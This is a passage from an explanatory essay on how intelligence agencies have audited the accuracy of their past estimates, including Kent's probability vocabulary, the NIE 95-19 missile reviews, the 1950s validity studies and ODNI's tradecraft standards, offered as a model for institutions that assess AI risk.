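# Accuracy audits of intelligence estimates as a model for institutions that assess AI risk

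## What is an accuracy audit of past estimates?

An accuracy audit of intelligence estimates compares a defined set of past judgments with what turned out to be true. The auditors check every judgment in the set, including the many that nobody complained about, and measure how often the agency was right and how well its stated uncertainty matched the outcomes. Agencies seldom do this. Most of their reviews examine a single failure or the quality of the reasoning, and neither kind measures how reliable the agency is.

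Artificial intelligence (AI) companies, government institutes and the independent evaluators that test the companies' systems issue judgments about uncertain dangers, as intelligence agencies do. They judge, for instance, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or whether its safeguards will hold against a determined attacker. A company may release a product, or a minister may postpone a new rule, based on these judgments before anyone knows whether they are right. Outsiders often cannot see the evidence, and a mistaken reassurance may look just like a sound one for years. Intelligence agencies have worked under such conditions since the early Cold War. Their *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), the yearly public report of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, now has a separate heading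 for AI.

### Estimates and the people who write them

*Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) uses "intelligence estimate" for any published assessment of something uncertain, present or future. In 2007, for example, US agencies judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program four years earlier. Someone in Tehran could have confirmed or denied this, but the agencies could not prove it, so their judgment was an estimate. One document usually contains many estimates, and the one on Iran also covered whether the program had restarted and how much fissile material the country had imported.

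In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that oversaw US estimates from 1952 to 1967, distinguishes fact from estimate using the example of an officer reporting on reconnaissance photographs. The officer reports an airfield with a runway 10,000 feet long, which is a fact. The officer then says it is "almost certainly" a military airfield, which is an estimate based on strong circumstantial evidence. The officer also says the country will "probably" extend the runway, which is a harder estimate because its leaders may not have decided yet.

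The most formal US estimates are National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which set out what the country's 18 intelligence organizations jointly believe (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes how they are produced. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts and outside experts, circulates terms of reference. One or more analysts write a draft, which senior officials from all the agencies then review, often at length. The agency heads and the Director of National Intelligence consider the result, and an agency that disagrees can record its dissent in the text or in a footnote. The finished document goes to the President, senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees. Its opening section, the "key judgments", holds the main conclusions.

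The council that runs this process is in some disorder. Several of its senior staff left in the summer of 2026, along with the official responsible for it, according to Griffin in *Estimating the estimators*, a newsletter on intelligence history.

### Words that stand for odds

Analysts mostly express uncertainty in words, and Kent learned early that people can read the same words very differently. In March 1951 an NIE called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase was meant to convey. Kent said 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from about 20 percent to about 80 percent.

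With one colleague, Kent drew up a table of five steps, from "almost certain" (about 93 percent) down to "almost certainly not" (about 7 percent). Other colleagues, whom Kent nicknamed the "poets", thought the precision bogus, and Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. The agencies have one now. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive that binds all of them, requires analysts to choose their terms from this scale:

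| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts may also state their confidence in a judgment, meaning how good the evidence and reasoning behind it are. They must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

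A shared scale helps only if readers use it too. In the survey behind the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, analysts and policy readers alike most often took "unlikely" to mean 20 percent, the bottom of the official range of 20 to 45 percent. The difference can matter a good deal. In March 2026 the Washington Post disclosed a council report that, according to Griffin, concluded that even a large-scale US assault on Iran would be "unlikely" to oust the country's ruling establishment. If the council meant the word in its official sense, it was allowing up to a 45 percent chance that the assault would succeed.

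### Post-mortems, tradecraft reviews and accuracy audits

A post-mortem is a review of one case, usually a failure, to find its causes. The 2002 NIE on Iraq is the obvious candidate. The agencies produced it in about four weeks at the request of the Senate Intelligence Committee's leaders, and wrongly judged that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service later attributed the error to heavy reliance on widely accepted judgments, a shortage of human sources (some of whose reports were wrong) and a disputed claim that some aluminum tubes were parts for enriching uranium.

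Findings like these can improve the next estimate, but they cannot show how often the agencies err, because people rarely investigate estimates that came true. Five bad failures in a decade would be a dismal record for an agency that made ten important judgments and an excellent one for an agency that made five hundred, yet the post-mortems could be identical. Friedman and Zeckhauser cite the Arab uprisings of 2011, after which members of Congress held hearings on why the agencies had not seen them coming. The agencies might have anticipated many other developments in the region, but they had no count to show whether they had.

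In a tradecraft review, reviewers check how analysts made an estimate, which they can do on the day of publication. ODNI requires every agency to run a program of such reviews against nine standards. Reviewers check, among other things, whether the analysts described the quality of their sources, explained their uncertainty, separated assumptions from evidence, considered alternatives and said what had changed since the last estimate. The eighth standard is accuracy, but it requires analysts to make the most accurate judgment possible with the information available. It does not require anyone to check years later whether the judgment was correct.

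Friedman and Zeckhauser think accuracy does not belong on that list, because analysts can follow excellent methods and still be wrong. Finding out whether good methods produce more accurate estimates requires measuring method and accuracy separately. Friedman and Zeckhauser quote the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who called the agencies' reliance on process standards a "massive institutional bet".

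An accuracy audit compares an agency's past estimates with what happened. The auditor first fixes which estimates to include, so that nobody can pick only the memorable ones, and then decides under stated rules whether each predicted event happened, a step called resolution. The next step is to compare the outcomes with the stated probabilities, for instance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the two. With enough cases, the auditor can tell whether events that the agency calls "likely" happen between 55 and 80 percent of the time. An audit does not explain why estimates were wrong, and an accurate estimate may still have come too late or had no influence on the people it was meant for.

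US agencies ran similar reviews, known as validity studies, from 1955 to about 1962. By 2014 Friedman and Zeckhauser could find no system for measuring the overall accuracy of the agencies' output. They cite Thomas Fingar, who oversaw analysis for the Director of National Intelligence from 2005 to 2008, as saying that no mechanism existed for evaluating collective performance.

### A worked example: NIE 95-19

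In November 1995 the agencies issued the National Intelligence Council's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995), usually known as NIE 95-19, to support decisions on a missile defense for North America. The council considered 18 countries. Its leading key judgment was that within 15 years no country other than the major declared nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile that could threaten the contiguous 48 states or Canada.

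The rest of the text, which the government declassified with deletions in 2024, was less absolute. The council rated the likelihood that any Third World country would develop an intercontinental missile by 2010 as "low", and it acknowledged that an unexpectedly fast North Korean program might produce one "as early as 2010". It also expected a shorter-range North Korean missile, the Taepo Dong 2, to be able to reach parts of Alaska and the far western Hawaiian islands, but the headline left out both states.

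The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that favored early deployment of a missile defense, complained in *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat* that President Clinton and opponents in Congress were already citing the judgment to argue against early deployment. The chairman of the House Committee on National Security asked Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), to review the estimate.

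The result, GAO's *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), is a tradecraft review in nearly pure form. The auditors assembled five standards from the published views of former intelligence officials, the reports of commissions and a CIA manual. A sound estimate should

- put numbers on its certainty where feasible, and not overstate it;
- state its assumptions;
- explore less likely futures that would overturn the conclusion;
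- allow dissent;
- admit gaps in the evidence.

NIE 95-19 met the last two, with 12 dissents and a section on intelligence gaps, but fell short on the other three. The auditors read its headline as a claim of 100 percent certainty and called that overstated, given the caveats and gaps elsewhere in the document. Two years earlier, the CIA had told Congress only that the probability of such a threat was low. The auditors also found that the estimate presented premises as findings. One was that no country with intercontinental missiles would sell one, and the support for it was a single paragraph.

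GAO did not assess the missile threat itself. Its staff could not question the authors because the Director of Central Intelligence refused access, arguing that such matters belonged to the congressional intelligence committees.

Congress also required a second review, by an independent panel chaired by Robert Gates, a former Director of Central Intelligence. Its report, released as the CIA's *NIE 95-19* (1996), harshly criticized the drafting of the estimate. The panel found that managers had rushed the work, and called the failure to deal more fully with Alaska and Hawaii "foolish from every possible perspective". It found no sign that politics had distorted the analysis. Having seen the background material, it also concluded that the case against such a threat before 2010 was stronger than the one the estimate presented. China, for example, had needed more than 20 years to develop one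 of its intercontinental missiles. The panel called an indigenously developed threat from the Third World "unlikely" in that period. This conclusion is compatible with GAO's finding because the estimate both overstated its certainty and included too little of the supporting evidence.

The council was right about the adversaries that worried its readers. When the 15 years ended in November 2010, no country hostile to the United States had a missile that could reach the contiguous states. North Korea had launched the Taepo Dong 2 in 2006 and a version meant to carry a satellite in 2009, but both launches failed. It first flight-tested an intercontinental missile in 2017.

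It is harder to say whether the estimate was literally correct. Its headline also covered friendly countries, and the council thought that India, Israel and Japan could each build an intercontinental missile in as little as five years if they chose. Israel does not disclose what its missiles can do. An auditor would need a rule for whether a friendly country's undisclosed missile counts as one that "could threaten" the United States, and would have to apply the same rule to every other estimate in the set.

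The outcome does not show that GAO was wrong. Something with a 10 percent chance fails to happen nine times in ten, so a flat "no" can turn out to be right even if the evidence did not justify that much certainty. But GAO's report did not help a reader in 1996 who wanted to know whether to expect a missile, and the Gates panel could offer only a better-argued forecast. By 2010 there was no failure for a post-mortem to explain, and successes like this tend to drop out of the record by which the public judges the agencies.

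An accuracy audit of this one estimate would show little more than that it was correct. The audit becomes informative when it covers every flat "no" the agencies issued in those years. If 99 in 100 held up, GAO was too strict; if 85 in 100 did, the agencies were habitually overconfident, and readers had good reason to discount the next one. The audit would also include the council's later work on the same subject. North Korea launched a smaller rocket, the Taepo Dong 1, in August 1998. The National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999) judged that by 2015 the United States would "most likely" face an intercontinental missile threat from North Korea and "probably" one from Iran. Iran had no such missile by 2015. North Korea had put a satellite into orbit in 2012 but did not test an intercontinental missile until 2017,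 so the judgment about North Korea is at best arguable. Based on these two documents, the estimate that GAO criticized has proved more accurate than the 1999 one.

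## How have intelligence agencies reviewed their own estimates since the 1950s?

Intelligence agencies normally review their own estimates and keep the results secret. The public knows about most of the older reviews only because governments later declassified the papers. US and British officials have started about ten review programs or studies since 1951, but only some checked whether the estimates had come true. NIE 95-19 was unusual because it received two reviews from outside the agencies that wrote it.

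### Britain's count of 1951

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which agrees assessments on behalf of the British agencies, was one of the first bodies to review its own estimates. According to Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, the committee commissioned a review in 1951 of its main studies of Communist intentions since January 1947. The reviewers had to establish how far events had confirmed the committee's conclusions and explain any errors.

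The reviewers found that events had confirmed 25 of the 36 assessments they examined and contradicted three, all about China. They classed the other eight as "not yet proved incorrect". They blamed a shortage of intercepted communications and admitted that they did not yet understand how the Chinese leaders thought.

The reviewers saw that their count of 25 correct judgments out of 28 settled cases made the committee's record look better than it was. A count of written judgments leaves out events that nobody wrote about, and the committee had completely missed the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and North Korea's attack on the South in 1950. The reviewers also admitted that the committee had sometimes drafted "somewhat equivocally" and so given itself a wide margin of error. In March 1950, for example, it considered when the Soviet Union might be ready to risk a major war. It judged war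 unlikely before 1952 but set no other time limit, so the assessment could have applied to the rest of the Cold War.

### Post-mortems, 1952 to 1964

The surprise in Korea also pushed the US agencies to review their work. In 1952 they had to estimate what an embargo, a blockade or air attacks on supply routes would do to Communist China. The effects depended on the Chinese economy, and the analysts discovered how little they knew about it. Kent's Office of National Estimates, which drafted the estimates, sent the agency heads a list of the gaps, and the Director of Central Intelligence assigned most of them to the CIA's economic researchers. Kent thought the exercise greatly improved the agencies' understanding of China.

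Officials called these reviews post-mortems, but the word had a narrower meaning then. The people who wrote an estimate recorded what they had not known when they wrote it, but did not assess whether its judgments were right. One summary, covering the first half of 1954, attributed the main weakness in estimates on the Soviet bloc to a lack of collected information, and the weakness in most other areas to a lack of research on information the agencies already had.

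By the end of 1954 the office had written well over 50 post-mortems. In April 1955 the agency heads, meeting as the Intelligence Advisory Committee, ordered one for every NIE, and the office produced 78 in 1957 and 1958. By then the post-mortems had become repetitive, because they kept listing gaps that everyone knew about and almost nobody could fill. They also duplicated a separate list of collection priorities that the agencies revised annually. Kent called the post-mortems "a major pain in the neck". In June 1964 the agency heads restricted them to cases in which the gaps were serious enough to affect intelligence on an important topic.

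### The validity studies, 1955 to about 1962

The April 1955 meeting also produced the first US program to check whether estimates had been right. The Director of Central Intelligence, who chaired the committee, proposed that the agencies review each estimate after six months to a year against what had happened since. Kent suspected that the proposal came about because outsiders had asked the committee's members once too often about their "batting average", meaning how often their estimates were right. He thought no question was more legitimate or harder to answer.

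The agencies usually did a validity study when they revised an old estimate. Each agency submitted a critique of the old estimate with its material for the new one. The Board of National Estimates, which Kent chaired, combined the critiques and cleared the result with the agencies. The people who had agreed on the estimate therefore also judged it, often with little to compare it against except their own newer opinion.

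The agencies completed about 150 studies on more than 200 estimates. They wrote four in 1955, 26 in 1956 and 28 in 1957, and then about 16 a year. The largest group dealt with the Soviet Union and its satellites, but the studies also covered the crises in Hungary, Suez and Taiwan and the political and economic outlook in nearly every region. Most had a summary of one or two pages, which found that the judgments were valid, that they were flawed, or that it was not yet possible to tell. The summaries gave no numbers or percentages. The declassified files have not yielded any common rules for choosing among the three findings.

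Most findings were favorable. Reviewers called an estimate on Spain "substantially correct" because Franco had kept power and the opposition, though more restless, had stayed weak. But they devoted much of their effort to the errors. A 1956 estimate had put the chance of a settlement in Algeria within 12 months at somewhat better than even. A year later, reviewers called this incorrect because the analysts had overestimated France's willingness to face the situation in Algeria and had not foreseen the French government's turn to the right or the intervention at Suez, which inflamed French nationalism.

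The reviewers could also be lenient. In 1959 they excused an estimate of Soviet science that had missed certain developments, on the ground that these were "of a kind which intelligence does not expect to predict". In other cases they had too little evidence to reach a verdict. New evidence about Soviet guided missiles, for example, tended to support the earlier estimates but was not enough to confirm them.

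The study of a 1958 estimate on China shows that such a check can itself be wrong. In mid-1959 the reviewers found most of the judgments still valid but thought the predictions of economic growth "too conservative". China was sliding into the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's drive for rapid industrialization. By 1963 analysts were arguing in the CIA's in-house journal about how Western intelligence had been so wrong about China's economic strength. The reviewers had corrected the estimate in the wrong direction, probably because they had no better information about the Chinese economy than the analysts who wrote it.

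### The 1958 study of the Soviet estimates

The most ambitious validity study, by Kent's deputy Abbot Smith, covered all of the more than 80 estimates on the USSR from late 1950 through 1957. Smith had expected to read the old papers and mark each judgment true or false, but reported that this had proved "in many respects" impossible. The papers contained hundreds of judgments, and Smith thought the large majority were sound, though the agencies could be perfectly sure of only a few.

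Smith then singled out three errors as "truly serious". The agencies did not foresee how Soviet policy, especially foreign policy, would change after Stalin died in 1953, and they took a long time to recognize the change adequately once it began. They gave no hint that upheavals like those in Eastern Europe in late 1956 were possible. They also failed to foresee the Soviet intervention in the Middle East in late 1955.

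All three were political, and Smith traced them to "resistance to the idea that change and development would occur in the Soviet Bloc". Smith did not think this amounted to a recurring bias that the agencies could simply correct, but still urged them to address their "disinclination to foresee or to recognize change". The shorter studies lend this some support, since in many of them reviewers attributed the errors to a failure to appreciate the strength of nationalism and popular unrest.

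An overall accuracy rate would have hidden what Smith found. In most countries and most years, politics carries on much as before, so analysts who always expect continuity will be right most of the time and miss nearly every turning point. One would expect analysts with that habit to make hundreds of sound judgments and three serious errors. Smith reached this finding by reading eight years of estimates together and asking which errors mattered most, and none of the one-page studies could have produced it.

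A similar study of ten years of estimates on India followed in 1961. Its author judged the record "a good one" but noted that some predictions may have failed only because U.S. policymakers changed policy after reading them.

The last validity study in the declassified files dates from June 1962, and no order ending the program has been found. Kent wrote that the Office of National Estimates was dismayed at its failure to do a more convincing job and relieved when the agency heads let the program "peter out". The office had managed reasonably well with measurable things, such as economic growth or the date when a new weapon would enter service. On less tangible matters, Kent complained, it often had nothing to compare an old estimate with except "just another estimate". Smith argued in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969) that a complete statistical tally was not worth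 attempting.

### The 1970s: a journal and a box score

The next push came from the White House. President Nixon believed that the agencies' handling of the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in missiles, had contributed to his defeat in the 1960 election. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, reportedly found better analysis in the newspapers. Marchio recounts in *Review of National Intelligence* that Nixon issued a directive in November 1971 in which he called the need for a better intelligence product "urgent".

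In 1972 the Director of Central Intelligence, Richard Helms, requested a study of the most important estimates of 1967, reasoning that five years was long enough to see how they had turned out. The study covered Vietnam, Soviet forces, China, Latin America and Africa. It found that judgments about what weapons existed in 1967 had generally held up, as had broad judgments about future capabilities and courses of action. Predictions of specific future weapons and force levels were "sometimes right on the mark" and sometimes far off.

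The study gave no overall score. Its author thought it unfair to judge an estimate by whether it predicted particular events, and preferred to ask whether the analysts had identified the major forces at work. By that standard, the author found no serious deficiencies in the 1967 estimates. But the standard is easy to meet, because an analyst can list the main forces at work in a country while saying little about which of them will prevail, which is usually what the reader wants to know.

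Helms also set up a small Product Review Group, which in 1974 became a Product Review Division with 13 people. The division wrote post-mortems in the modern sense on the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, which the agencies had failed to foresee, and on India's nuclear test of 1974. In September 1974 its deputy chief complained that apart from these two cases the division had neglected its main business, the review of finished intelligence. During a two-month trial, each officer then read the reports on one region or topic every day and recorded on a standard sheet which of the director's official "key intelligence questions" each report addressed, what was notable in it and how good it was.

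In one batch of 99 current reports from November 1974, a reviewer rated more than half "marginal" or "filler". Some reports contradicted earlier ones, some had titles that the text did not support, and others relied on dubious sources or overstated their case. The reviewers judged usefulness and workmanship, which they could do within weeks, and did not try to establish how often the agencies' forecasts came true.

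The division published its findings in a classified journal, the *Review of National Intelligence*, which first went out in February 1975 to about 75 readers. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), whose daily notices the division had reviewed, objected to the tone and did not think his agency's notices should count as national intelligence. One of his division chiefs asked about the reviewers, "Who are all these anonymous people?" The division answered in the next issue with a list of its officers' degrees and years of service.

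Marchio gives several reasons why the journal lasted only three issues. The Product Review Division never obtained a formal charter, although its deputy chief had asked for one in 1974, arguing that reviewers were "about as welcome in some quarters as tax collectors". In 1975 congressional investigations of the agencies took up the staff's time. William Colby, the director who had sponsored the journal, left office in January 1976, and the two officials who ran the project had left by that summer. Their successor announced in the August 1976 issue that the office had too few people to continue.

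Later in the decade officials tried counting again, keeping a running "box score" of the forecasts in political estimates for one year. Half of the predicted events never resolved, so nobody could say whether the forecasts had been right. In a substantial number of the other cases, the event happened, "but not quite in the way described", or the forecast had been a truism, like predicting that the sun would rise. The officials concluded that the exercise was futile. A fairer conclusion might have been that the problem lay in the estimates, which contained many statements nobody could check.

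### The CIA's evaluators and the Nicoll report

In the 1980s the CIA's Product Evaluation Staff judged the quality of finished analysis. Its chief, Helene Boatner, wrote in 1984 that accuracy was one key ingredient of quality, but that how often analysts could expect to be right depended on the subject, because the relation between known and unknown facts is fixed in physics, predictable within a range in economics, and highly irregular in politics. If Boatner was right, an agency's average accuracy would mainly reflect which subjects it covered. For decades the CIA's evaluators sent their results mostly to a few supervisors and senior managers.

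Britain's own review covered a narrower question, how well the Joint Intelligence Committee had warned of foreign aggression. According to the Military Intelligence Museum, the Cabinet's Intelligence Coordinator received the report from Douglas Nicoll, a wartime codebreaker who had risen to deputy director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. According to The Independent, the report described exactly how the committee had repeatedly let itself be surprised, and it reached the committee 29 days before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982.

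The Joint Intelligence Committee (1982) discussed the report at several meetings that March and recorded that it "was alert to the lessons". The minutes, listed by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, show that members considered how to release the report to allied agencies, and whether a senior official who found it "fascinating" could have a summary with a lower classification. On 1 April, the day before the Falklands invasion, the committee noted that Prime Minister Thatcher thought the report "excellent". The lessons had reached the highest level of government but did not prevent the next surprise, though four weeks was very little time to change how a committee works.

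The government then asked Nicoll to examine the Falklands case too. His second verdict was less harsh because he thought the invasion had been very hard to predict.

### The reform law of 2004 and Directive 203

The attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons led Congress to pass the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). One section of the act, *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* (50 U.S.C. § 3364), requires the director to assign a person or office to review finished intelligence regularly and in detail. The reviewers may not take part in producing finished intelligence. They choose the topics to examine each year and may recommend improvements.

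The law requires the reviewers to examine the analysts' methods, such as their use of sources and treatment of uncertainty, but it does not require them to check whether the judgments came true.

In 2007 the director put these requirements into Intelligence Community Directive 203, the first version of ODNI's *Analytic Standards*. The directive noted that accuracy, the eighth tradecraft standard, is "sometimes difficult to establish" and that reviewers can evaluate it only in retrospect, if the necessary information becomes available.

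ODNI assigned the reviews to its Analytic Integrity and Standards Group. As Riehle describes the process, the group draws a random sample of products from all the agencies each year. Two graders separately score each product from 0 to 3 on each standard, then agree on a joint score, which a third grader checks. The graders normally don't score accuracy because it is so hard to determine. The DIA has run a similar review board since about 2008, with pairs of analysts grading work from divisions other than their own.

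Such scores may be unreliable. Critics whom Riehle cites warn that a tired grader may look for surface signs that an analyst followed the standards, and that different graders can give the same product very different scores. The DIA Office of the Inspector General (2023) examined whether the agency's tradecraft programs complied with the directive.

The CIA's later and larger version was the Quality Evaluation Program. Its former head describes it in *Principles of Intelligence Analysis* (2021) as a system of "peer review" in which evaluators with decades of experience examined thousands of products after publication. In 2016, with support from the agency's top officials, the program began posting products and their evaluations on the CIA's internal network, where every analyst could read them. It then met internal resistance and had largely ended by 2018, for reasons the CIA has not disclosed.

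The Office of the Director of National Intelligence made some attempts to score accuracy. From about 2013 it put more resources into this work and began to check the key judgments in the products it reviewed. Riehle cites a declassified evaluation of the Office of Naval Intelligence for fiscal year 2015, in which graders found that 87 percent of the intelligence community's judgments about the future "tested accurate", compared with about 56 percent of the naval office's.

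The gap should interest anyone who relies on naval intelligence, and a tradecraft score could not have shown it. But the graders also described 45 percent of all judgments as "unclear". If they left those out of the count, 87 percent is the success rate only for judgments clear enough to check, and the rate for all judgments could be much lower. The group did not try to track the figures from year to year, so they do not show whether either record was improving. Riehle's account suggests that the group tests accuracy only when someone asks.

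The CIA appears to have kept its own count. Michael Morell, a former acting director, said in the mid-2010s that the agency tracks how well its judgments hold up over time, and that the results look like baseball fielding percentages rather than batting averages. A good batter gets a hit about three times in ten, while a good fielder handles well over 90 percent of chances cleanly, so Morell was claiming a very high success rate. He may be right, but he did not give the figures or the rules behind them, and analysts can easily reach a high rate by making mostly safe judgments. Smith made this point in 1969, when he compared the score to that of a major-league team playing amateurs on a sandlot.

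### Why the programs lapsed

Most of these efforts began after a shock or a complaint from above. The Korean War led to the US post-mortems, Nixon's anger led to the review staff of the 1970s, and the September 2001 attacks and Iraq led to the 2004 law. Interest faded as the shock receded. The validity studies are a partial exception because they grew out of a routine discussion of post-mortems, but they too ended without anyone defending them.

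Secrecy made it easier to drop the reviews. The CIA released some of the validity studies only in 2006, and the British government declassified the minutes on Nicoll's report in 2012. The *Review of National Intelligence* also stayed inside the agencies. Readers complained that it neglected policymakers' views, and its editor suggested sending it to some of them but acknowledged that the idea caused "real concern". Policymakers, who had the most reason to want the reviews, therefore mostly did not see them and could not object when they stopped. Many intelligence officers still think reviews belong inside the system. A retired CIA executive defended that view in *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, published in The Contrarian after the agency publicly retracted some of its assessments in 2026.

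Several programs depended on one or two sponsors. While managing counterintelligence analysis for the Defense Department in 2011 and 2012, Riehle revived a product review that had produced little usable data, but it did not last long after Riehle left. Senior officials backed the CIA's Quality Evaluation Program in 2016, but it was nearly gone two years later.

Other programs had no workable method. The validity studies had no common rules for calling a judgment right or wrong, and the officials who kept the box score could not resolve half of their cases. Both were attempts to score estimates that had not been written to be scored.

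A 1980 report on national estimates argued that checking predictions does not help policymakers, because most have already chosen an objective and want to know what would make it more likely. That may be true of an official reading a single estimate to support a settled policy. But members of Congress had to decide in 1996 how much weight to give an unqualified statement about missiles, and they could have used a record of how often such statements had proved correct.

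ODNI's review program has lasted longer than the validity studies did, and it has much of what they lacked. A law requires someone to run it, keeps the reviewers out of production and specifies what they should look for. The original text, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, also required the director to report the findings of every review to the congressional intelligence committees by December 1 each year. The U.S. Congress (2025) repealed that duty in December 2025, weakening the program's legal support. It added an annual survey of intelligence employees on the objectivity of analysis, and required annual training on the analytic standards, with its own report. The law still does not require anyone to check whether the estimates were right.

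## Can a judgment written in words be scored?

Officials who leave accuracy out of their reviews often say that nobody can measure it. Smith, who had tried in the 1950s to mark eight years of estimates about the Soviet Union true or false, argued in 1969 that a complete statistical audit of NIEs was impossible and that even a finished one would not fairly measure their quality. Friedman and Zeckhauser answered much of this argument in 2014. Auditors can score hedged judgments if they have many of them, but Smith was right that some important statements cannot be audited, including most that begin with "if".

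### Smith's objections and the replies

Smith complained first about volume. The agencies had produced 1,200 to 1,500 NIEs since 1950, and Smith estimated that they contained 25,000 or more judgments. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that the work could be shared, and that four people who each checked one judgment a day would keep up. That is slightly too few, since four people would check about 1,000 judgments in a working year and Smith's total implies about 1,300. A fifth person would make up the difference, and a random sample would be enough for most purposes.

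Hedged wording looks harder to score. By Smith's reading, analysts who call an event "probable" give it a 60 or 65 percent chance, so they are not plainly wrong if it fails to happen. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose judging many such estimates together. A poker player who misjudges the odds may win a hand but will lose over many, and an agency's misuse of "probable" will likewise show up over many estimates.

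"Possible" is hard to score this way. Smith thought the word meant only that something was not out of the question, so it conveyed no probability that an auditor could check. Readers also disagree about what probability it implies. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), which tests how language models read such words, cites a synthesis of 20 studies covering 52 expressions, in which people broadly agreed on the meaning of most expressions but notably not on "possible".

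Smith also asked what an auditor should do if the agencies estimated 500 Soviet missiles and the true number was 510. The auditor can set a margin in advance, say 10 percent, and apply it to every count.

Many judgments have no known outcome. Analysts may write that a foreign leader is in serious trouble, and if nothing comes of it, nobody learns whether the trouble was real. Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge this and add that outsiders can rarely verify leaders' preferences and mindsets. They argue that agencies should still measure what they can, as hospitals record survival rates even though they struggle to track the more subjective parts of patient care. This approach is reasonable if nobody presents the score as covering everything. An auditor can check a judgment about a missile test more easily than one about intentions, so the score will overrepresent the measurable subjects on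 which, by Kent's account, analysts did fairly well.

Conditional estimates are a greater loss. Officials often want to know how another country would respond if the United States took some action, and if the United States does not act, nobody can check the answer. Friedman and Zeckhauser offer no direct answer to this problem. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied a Canadian intelligence unit and left the conditional judgments, 15 percent of its 3,881, out of their scores. An auditor could score the conditional estimates whose condition came true, but that sample would be biased, since officials sometimes take an action because analysts predicted a good result.

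Smith doubted that a high score would mean much, because most judgments in an NIE are easy. An auditor could count only the important ones, but people would disagree about which those were. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that managers rate each estimate's priority when analysts write it. This keeps hindsight from affecting which estimates are scored, but it would miss errors in assumptions that everyone takes for granted. Smith imagined a sentence from 1958 that begins "Since no change is to be expected in the Sino-Soviet relationship". Hardly anyone would have marked that clause as important at the time, but China and the Soviet Union soon split, and it turned out to be a very bad mistake.

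Sometimes only the document as a whole conveys the judgment. In a September 1962 estimate, the agencies discussed at length whether the Soviet Union would put offensive missiles in Cuba. Smith points out that the agencies never said the Soviets would even "probably" refrain, although the estimate left an unmistakable impression that they would. Robert Kennedy later wrote that it had advised the President "without reservation" that Cuba would not become a strategic base. An auditor who collected only explicit probability words would have found no such verdict to score. Friedman and Zeckhauser would require authors to list their conclusions, which helps with new estimates. For old ones, an auditor can ask several people to read the whole document and say what probability it conveys.

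Smith had called such an audit impossible, but ended the article with a small one. It compares NIE forecasts for seven important Soviet weapons systems with the dates when the weapons appeared. A 1954 estimate, for instance, said that the Soviet Union could have an intercontinental missile ready for series production in about 1963, or in 1960 at the earliest. The missile entered service in 1960. Smith concluded that no important new Soviet weapon of the previous 15 or 20 years had appeared without warning. This is a real finding about surprise, but six of the seven weapons were already in service, and a list that starts from weapons that appeared cannot show how many the agencies forecast that never did.

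### Extracting the judgments

An auditor has to turn prose into a list of claims before scoring anything. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) presents a method for doing this with documents that weren't written to be scored. Most of the team worked at the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. They tested the method on 14 documents about political and security questions: the declassified key judgments of two NIEs, three reports from the defense publisher Jane's and nine forecasts from Stratfor, a private intelligence company.

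The team extracted every unconditional forecast from each document and kept the original wording, even when it was extremely vague. Rewording or dropping the bad forecasts would have meant scoring a better document than the one readers received. One sentence could contain several forecasts. The 2007 estimate on Iraq judged that outside actors were not likely to be "a major driver of violence or the prospects for stability". The team recorded this as two forecasts, one about violence and one about stability, and the people who later checked the outcomes found the first wrong and the second right.

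Mandel and Barnes had an easier start because the Canadian analysts had already sorted their own judgments by type, subject to a manager's review. About 60 percent were unconditional forecasts and 25 percent were explanations, such as the probable cause of a past event. The researchers counted a forecast once if it appeared in both the key judgments and the body of a report. Without that rule, an agency could raise its score by repeating its safest claims.

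For future estimates, Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts enter their main judgments in a central database when they submit a report. The system could then prompt for the outcome when each forecast fell due. The database would also show whether the agencies had considered an event before it happened, even if they had thought it unlikely. Britain's 1951 count of written judgments could not show this.

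### Turning words into numbers

The easiest method is a fixed table that gives each word one number. The middle of ODNI's current range for "likely" is 67.5 percent. Smith used 60 or 65. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest 65 or 69, where 69 is an average over 20 studies of how people read the word. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), another comparison of language models with people, takes values of 72 and 70 percent from studies published in 1967 and 1982. These values are close, but the table must match the scale in force when the analysts wrote. A chart printed with the 2007 estimate on Iran spaced seven terms evenly, which put "very unlikely" at about 21 percent. On today's scale the term means 5 to 20 percent, with a midpoint of 12.5.

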